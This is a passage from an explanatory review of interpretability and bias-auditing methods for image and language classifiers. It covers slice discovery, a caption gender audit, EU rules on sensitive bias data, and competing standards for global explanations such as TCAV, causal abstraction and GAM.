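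The comparison gives CB-SLICE an advantage because its concept vocabulary already included the attributes it was meant to find. For CelebA, the class was the person's sex, and the other 39 labelled attributes, including hair colour and make-up, served as concepts. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs complete and accurate concept labels.

Other recent methods reduce the labelling needed. LADDER, which *CASPER* (2026) reviews, places images and text in a shared space. For each class, it subtracts the average position of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones, and retrieves sentences that describe the difference. It then assigns attribute labels automatically. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) searches for failing groups in medical images using written reports and patient data, which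 hospitals may already have. For language models, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, let an algorithm choose which errors a person should check. On several groups of comments in a test of toxicity detection, 2% to 10% of the group labels were enough for competitive accuracy. Peng and colleagues, in *Position*, recommend sparse autoencoders as another source of unsuspected attributes.

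It is hard to tell how well these methods would do on a new problem. *GH-ESD* (2025), which extends the search to models that locate and outline objects, points out that existing benchmarks mostly contain simple correlations like those in Waterbirds and CelebA.

### An audit of image captions without gender or object labels

Earlier audits of captioning models needed images with labels for both gender and objects. In October 2026, Tokas and colleagues published an audit of ten captioning models that used neither. They applied Hide and Seek, which covers a named object and records how the output changes. For captions, the output was

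gender score = (total probability of male words) − (total probability of female words)

where the words came from a fixed list with entries such as "he" and "her". If covering a tie lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5, the tie contributes 0.3 towards male wording in that image. Captions without any gendered words did not count.

For each model, Tokas and colleagues ranked 79 objects by their average contribution and listed the 20 most male and the 20 most female. The male list included "tie" for nine of the ten models, "toaster" for eight, and "backpack" and "sandwich" for seven. The female list included "cake" for seven models, and "hair dryer", "teddy bear", "carrot" and "umbrella" for six.

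These counts do not measure the size of the effects, and some of the smaller counts could be due to chance. If each model ranked the objects at random, a given object would appear in the male list of nine or more models about 3 times in 100,000, so the result for ties is very unlikely to be chance. But a given object would appear in six or more lists about 2% of the time, which amounts to one or two of the 79 objects. The models were also given the same images with the same regions covered, so an error in covering an object could affect all ten.

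Three of the objects have some independent support. When Meister and colleagues predicted gender labels in COCO from lists of objects, ties were among the strongest signs of "male", and hair dryers and teddy bears were among the strongest signs of "female". The captioning models may have learned these associations from similar photographs. Part of the effect for ties could also come from the chest and collar, which the covered region may include.

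The audit still depends on words people chose in advance. It could test only the 79 object names from COCO, so it could not detect the influence of unlisted objects, such as an apron or a wheelchair, however strongly they affected the captions. It also could not detect the influence of a grassy background or a person's pose.

### Limits on collecting sensitive labels

The labels an auditor needs for attributes such as ethnicity or health often do not exist. Buolamwini and Gebru describe an earlier US government test of gender classifiers in which country of origin was used in place of ethnicity, and none of the test's ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. They also point out that nobody can compare the accuracy of skin cancer detection between skin types unless the images are labelled by skin type.

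European Union law restricts who may collect such labels. Data protection law gives special protection to data on matters such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on that list, but a label for skin colour might count as information about ethnic origin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced the AI Act's rule on using specially protected data to look for bias. The new rule, Article 4a, is broader than the old Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk AI systems.

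Providers of high-risk systems may now process this data as far as is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security measures such as pseudonyms protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
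- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the data was necessary and why other data would not do.

Article 4a extends the permission, under the same conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. It applies where bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. One example in the regulation is a tool that scores applications for public permits. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026, while the change was still a proposal, that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited.

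The extended permission does not require anyone to test for bias or to disclose their ethnicity or health to an auditor. Under its conditions, a company may not use real people's sensitive data if generated faces are good enough to reveal a bias. The company must delete the labels afterwards, so it may have to collect them again to audit the next version of its model. The ban on access by other parties could make it difficult to give the labels to an independent auditor.

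## What should a general explanation of a model's behaviour mean?

Researchers disagree about what a global explanation has to achieve. Some regard an explanation as an answer to a "why" or "how" question, and others as a hypothesis that links causes to effects. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes this disagreement and argues that what makes an explanation good depends on its goal, audience and context. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers call models interpretable without defining the word, and asked that every such claim specify a definition.

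Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms. They define global interpretability as knowing which patterns are present in general. They suggest that people need it for scientific understanding or for detecting bias, while someone refused a loan needs the reason for that one decision. This leaves open what kind of knowledge about the patterns is enough, a question with at least five answers.

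| What the explanation should be | What it would tell us about "bedroom" | Where the idea appears |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that predicts the outputs | Which labelled concepts to look for in order to guess the network's answer | Surrogates, including ELUDE |
| A sufficient set of concepts | Which concept scores preserve the network's accuracy | Yeh and colleagues' completeness |
| A true statement about sensitivity | Whether a shift towards "bed" raises the class score | TCAV |
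| An account of the mechanism | Which steps lead the network to its answer | Causal abstraction |
| An idealisation | A simplified picture, false in some details, that helps a person understand the network | Philosophy of science |

### Predicting the outputs

A predictive rule has the advantage that people can test it. Doshi-Velez and Kim call one such test forward simulation. A person receives the explanation and a new input, then tries to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

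Accurate prediction is weaker evidence about how the model reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. They point out that researchers who use fidelity to measure faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

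This assumption can fail. Suppose one network predicts "bedroom" whenever it detects a bed, and another whenever it detects a pillow. In a concept dataset of 1,000 photographs, 300 show both a bed and a pillow, and 700 show neither.

| Photographs | Network that uses beds | Network that uses pillows | Rule "bedroom if there is a bed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 with a bed and a pillow | Bedroom | Bedroom | Bedroom |
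| 700 with neither | Other | Other | Other |
| Outside the dataset: a bare bed frame in a shop | Bedroom | Other | Bedroom |
| Outside the dataset: a sofa with pillows | Other | Bedroom | Other |

The rule has a fidelity of 100% for both networks on the dataset, although the second network ignores beds. Labelling the pillows would not help, because the labels for beds and pillows would be identical. Only photographs that show one without the other could separate the two networks.

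A sufficient set of concepts has the same weakness. Either "bed" or "pillow" alone is enough to recover every prediction of both networks on this dataset. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) similarly argue in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* that when features are correlated, several explanations of a single prediction can fit the model's behaviour equally well, but at most one matches its reasoning.

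The weights in a rule also depend on the vocabulary, just as the amount of "bed" changed when "curtain" was labelled too. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

A predictive rule is still a good explanation for someone who only needs to anticipate the network's answers on photographs like those in the dataset. It is a poor guide to the network's answers on unfamiliar photographs, where people often most want an explanation.

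### Saying something true about sensitivity

Kim and colleagues set a less demanding standard, treating an interpretation as a translation from a network's internal values into human concepts. They accept that it may leave part of the network's behaviour unexplained and cannot cover every concept people have. An explanation can meet this standard by showing that moving the internal values towards "striped" raises the "zebra" score, even if stripes account for only some of the decisions.

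This makes the claim less vulnerable to missing labels. If the CAV represents beds, a true statement about beds remains true even if nobody has labelled wallpaper. But a list of true statements may be far from complete, and the list does not show what is missing.

A statement about a class may also be false for many of its members. Kim and colleagues describe TCAV explanations as true for a whole class, not just one input. Yet with a TCAV score of 0.6, moving toward the concept would not raise the class score for 40% of the images, so a reader who applies the explanation to a single photograph may be misled.

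### Describing the mechanism

The networks that use beds and pillows give different answers on some photographs, so a good enough collection of test images would reveal the difference. Two networks can also agree on every possible photograph and still work differently. Suppose they calculate:

Network 1: bed and (lamp or curtain)

Network 2: (bed and lamp) or (bed and curtain)

The two formulas are logically equivalent, so the networks give the same output for every photograph, edited or not. But only Network 1 computes an intermediate result for "lamp or curtain".

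Causal abstraction is a formal way to test claims about such intermediate steps. A researcher writes down a simple causal model of the computation and matches each of its variables to a group of activations. The researcher then copies those activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another. The simple model is a correct account if it predicts the network's output after every such swap.

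Suppose one photograph shows a bed but no lamp or curtain, and another shows a lamp but no bed. Neither network classifies either photograph as a bedroom. If we copy the value of "lamp or curtain" from the second photograph into Network 1's run on the first, the output changes to "bedroom". In Network 2, "bed and lamp" and "bed and curtain" are false for both photographs, so copying either value changes nothing.

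This example also shows a problem with one test of explanation methods. Under the assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions. An accurate account of the mechanism would fail that test here, because the two networks go through different steps.

Causal abstraction still depends on concepts. The researcher has to propose the variables and find the activations that correspond to them, which may require labelled examples. Researchers will not test a variable such as "lamp or curtain" unless someone thinks of it.

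Lobet and Chiaromonte prefer to build the explanation into the prediction. For each input, their networks calculate a list of weights, multiply these by features that people can interpret, and add up the results to produce the output. A concept bottleneck's class layer works in much the same way, except that it uses the same weights for every input. But in a test with artificial images, one version of their network classified accurately while its explanations picked out the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. People may therefore learn very little from an explanation even when it is part of how the network makes its prediction.

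An accurate account of the mechanism describes only the network. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who train a network to predict a phenomenon and then explain the network to learn about the phenomenon. Even if the predictions and the explanation were both perfect, the process inside the network might differ from the one that produces the phenomenon. The explanation could suggest a hypothesis, but scientists would need other evidence to support it. For example, a network might predict a disease from a pattern in scans even if the pattern plays no part in causing the disease.

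### Simplifying on purpose

An explanation that reproduced both a network's outputs and its mechanism exactly might be as hard to understand as the network. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that an explanation can provide real understanding without matching the network's outputs perfectly or using a similar algorithm. Critics say that methods based on a surrogate model offer rationalisations, because the surrogate runs a different algorithm and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher replies that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models, which deliberately misrepresent the things they describe.

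This defence needs a way to tell helpful distortions from harmful ones. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares two scientific models. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not interact, which is false, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. In 2021, the Dutch health institute used a nitrogen pollution model in which deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while deposits from farms travelled much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the simplification.

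Sullivan used a test from the philosophy of science, under which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She applied it to methods that rank input features by importance and to methods that look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, and found that leading examples of both often fail. Fleisher had been more favourable to the methods that rank features.

The same test applies to rules over concepts. A rule is clearer without wallpaper if wallpaper never changes a prediction in the photographs that matter to the user. But leaving out a watermark that decides some of those predictions misrepresents what makes a difference to them. A rule also fails the test if it gives a large weight to lamps when lamps don't affect the network's predictions.

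It is hard to know which omissions are harmless. Physicists can add terms for the interactions between particles to the gas law and see that each new term contributes less than the last. A rule over concepts is not by itself evidence that what it omits is unimportant. The nearest equivalent to the physicists' check is to add back the residual and measure how much the predictions change.

Philosophers also disagree about how much the false parts of a model contribute to understanding. Some argue that they only make the model more convenient, and that all the understanding comes from the true parts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) reports no consensus on whether only true explanations can provide understanding. It adds that a surrogate for a whole model may provide a different kind of understanding from an explanation of a single prediction. For example, someone can know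 roughly how a classifier treats bedrooms without knowing why it called a particular hotel lobby a bedroom.

### General over which inputs?

An average can hide a strong effect. Suppose a watermark appears in 2% of a class's images and raises the probability of that class by 0.5 whenever it is present. Its average effect over the class is

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.01

A wooden floor that appears in every image and raises the probability of a class by 0.01 has the same average effect as a watermark that appears in fewer images but raises the probability proportionally more. The floor would hardly ever change the classifier's decision, while the watermark could change it in many of the images where it appears. An explanation could distinguish the two by reporting how common each concept is and how strong its effect is when present.

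TCAV uses neither number, and it counts every image of the class, whether or not the image contains the concept. The watermark's TCAV score would therefore depend mostly on the 98% of images that have no watermark. If a shift towards the watermark would raise the class score for all of them, the watermark's TCAV score would be close to 1.

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, chose differently. For each image, Visual-TCAV estimates how much a concept contributed to the class score:

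1. Compute a CAV and use it to map where in the image the network detects the concept.
2. Increase the layer's activations step by step from zero to their actual values, and add up each activation's effect on the class score.
3. Keep the positive effects that match the concept in both position and direction, and add them up.

The global explanation averages these contributions, typically over 200 images. For "striped" and "zebra", any zebra photographs work. For concepts that occur only sometimes, De Santis and colleagues use only images that contain them, such as photographs of church interiors for pews and frescoes, and of exteriors for steeples. The result therefore doesn't depend on how common the concept is. In the watermark example, the average would show the strong effect but not that it concerns only 2% of the class.

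The size of a contribution can matter as much as its sign. De Santis and colleagues trained five small networks on images of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, adding letter tags to between 0% and 100% of the training images. They tested the networks on images with the wrong tags. Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose, so networks trained with more tags relied more on them. Visual-TCAV's contributions closely followed this change. TCAV gave high scores to both tags and objects in most of the networks trained with tags, so it did not show which mattered more.

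A list of contributions can miss the rule a network follows. For example, the network trained only on tagged images classified every image without a "C" or "T" tag as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag a contribution of nearly zero. But the method counts only positive evidence from concepts it detects in the image, so it could not express the network's rule, which depended on the "C" and "T" tags being absent.

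An explanation also depends on which images of the class it is computed on. One of the networks De Santis and colleagues examined misclassified an ox as a dalmatian, largely because of its spots. An explanation computed only on photographs of dalmatians would show that spots are important, but not that spots on another animal can cause a mistake. An auditor should also include images that the network wrongly assigns to the class.

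A single explanation averaged over a set of images may be wrong even for those images. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) avoid this by giving each subpopulation its own explanation. Their method, GAM, converts the local explanation for each input into a ranking of features with weights that add up to 1. It then groups inputs with similar rankings and reports each group's most typical ranking and its size.

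A test of GAM used artificial data with two features, A and B. Only A was informative in one half of the data, and only B in the other.

| Group found by GAM | Inputs | Importance of A | Importance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 953 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1,047 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If every member of each group had these typical values, a single average would give A an importance of about 0.47 and B about 0.53. A reader would infer that the network usually weighs both features, but it doesn't do so for either group. When the researchers made A the informative feature for 75% of the data, GAM assigned 72% of the inputs to the group that relies on A.

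For "bedroom", such groups might separate hotel rooms from children's rooms. But GAM needs features that already have a clear meaning, so using it on photographs would first require concept scores, and the groups could differ only in concepts from the vocabulary. GAM also ignores whether a feature counts for or against a class, so two groups could receive the same explanation even if lamps count for the class in one and against it in the other. The user has to choose the number of groups, although a standard measure of how well the groups separate can help.

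Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring how faithful an explanation method is for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful. They expect almost every method to be unfaithful somewhere, because a simplification loses information. For example, a rule for "bedroom" might be reliable for photographs of homes but not of shops, and a user who knew this could still use it for homes.

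### Understandable to whom?

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people can use a sum over concepts. They recruited 125 people through Mechanical Turk and gave each ten photographs. One group received explanations with 8 concepts, a second received 16, a third received 32, and a fourth received ten example images for each class instead. People in the first three groups ticked the concepts they saw in each photograph, and the interface calculated a score for each of four classes from the ticks.

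| Explanation | Concepts in the photograph that people recognised | Correct predictions of the model's output | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed a larger share of what was in the picture. Their prediction accuracy was always well above the 25% expected from guessing among four classes, but the concepts had little or no advantage over the example images, which also took less time.

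Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the prediction figures for concepts by taking the class that scored highest according to each person's ticks, not by asking people to guess the class. They also used only photographs for which the explanation gives the model's answer when all the concepts are marked correctly. Someone who marked every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100%, so the 35-point shortfall with 8 concepts comes entirely from concepts that people missed or ticked by mistake. In normal use, the explanation itself would also fail to match the model's answer for some photographs.

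The study is too small to show which kind of explanation is better. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 31 people, and the 4.8-point difference between 8 concepts and example images has a standard error of about 7 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points in favour of the examples to 18 points in favour of the concepts.

In a second task, participants saw the accuracy of explanations of different lengths and chose the one they preferred. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32, which the 37-term sum for "bedroom" exceeds. The participants had little experience of machine learning, and the researchers acknowledge that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations.

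The limit also comes from a task that required people to judge every concept by hand, whereas someone reading a global explanation could stop after the largest weights. According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, how much people can handle may depend on their time, their expertise and how the explanation is organised. They call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". A furniture dealer might treat bed, headboard and footboard as one chunk, and an explanation that grouped them could include more concepts without becoming harder to read.

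Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people made decisions with help from an AI system. Explanations reliably improved people's judgements about whether hotel reviews were deceptive. But when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, nearly all types of explanation added little to what they could work out for themselves.

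A helpful explanation can still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by learning to trust the model when the explanation looked sensible, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They warn that a convincing but unfaithful explanation could do serious harm in court, where a judge might believe that it describes how the model predicted a defendant's risk of reoffending.

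### Long vocabularies and short explanations

A longer list of concepts can account for more of a model's behaviour, but people find long lists hard to use. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a more general form of this conflict, in which explanations designed only to be faithful to the model may be of no use to anyone, while those that people find helpful may have little to do with what the model did.

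The conflict is less severe if a method searches a large vocabulary but shows the reader only the concepts that matter most for each class. For example, it can search 660 concepts and show only the top eight for "bedroom". A different eight may matter for "kitchen". A developer could see a longer list from the same analysis.

Shortening the list does not remove the conflict, because a shorter list leaves more unexplained. If the 37-term sum reproduced 80% of the network's decisions and its eight largest terms reproduced 60%, a person who saw only those eight terms would need to know the 60% figure, but the published fidelity is usually that of the full rule. Dropping terms can also change the best weights for those that remain, since the full rule splits weight between related concepts such as "bed" and "pillow".

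### What an honest explanation should report

A list of concepts is not enough to judge a global explanation. The sources recommend different additional information, which could accompany every explanation.

The first is the kind of claim. Lipton asks for a fixed definition, and Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that the evidence match the claim.

Researchers should also report the explanation's vocabulary and concept dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise matching the concept dataset to the training data, which is often hard to do, but readers at least need to know which dataset was used. Testing an interpretation on several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues advise, would show whether the choice of dataset matters.

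A general explanation should report both its fidelity and its residual. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal implies reporting fidelity separately for different kinds of input, and Interpretable Basis Decomposition and ELUDE both include the residual in the explanation. If an effect applies to only some inputs, the explanation should also state how often it applies and how large it is when the concept is present.

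The last item is a causal check. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that explanations should ideally be causal, not just correlational. CaCE is one suitable test. If nobody has done such a test, whoever presents the explanation should say so.

The table applies this list to ELUDE's explanation of "bedroom" from the experiment with all 365 scenes.

| Item | What is known for "bedroom" |
|---|---|
| Kind of claim | A rule over labelled concepts predicts the network's output |
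| Vocabulary | 660 attributes |
| Concept dataset | ADE20k |
| Fidelity | The rule recovers more than 80% of the network's "bedroom" predictions |
| Residual | Up to 20% of those predictions; across all scenes, fidelity was still only just over 70% after adding 64 unlabelled dimensions |
| Causal check | None |

Even the 80% figure is incomplete, because it covers only photographs that the network classifies as bedrooms. A rule that predicted "bedroom" for every photograph would score 100%. A reader also needs to know how often the rule predicts "bedroom" when the network does not.

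*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that claims about a model should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. "The network recognises bedrooms by their beds" is too vague to meet that standard. A better claim would be that replacing the bed with empty floor in photographs of homes lowers the probability of "bedroom" by at least 0.3 in nine cases out of ten. Researchers who had used ADE20k could publish that prediction for others to test on the bedrooms in Pascal.
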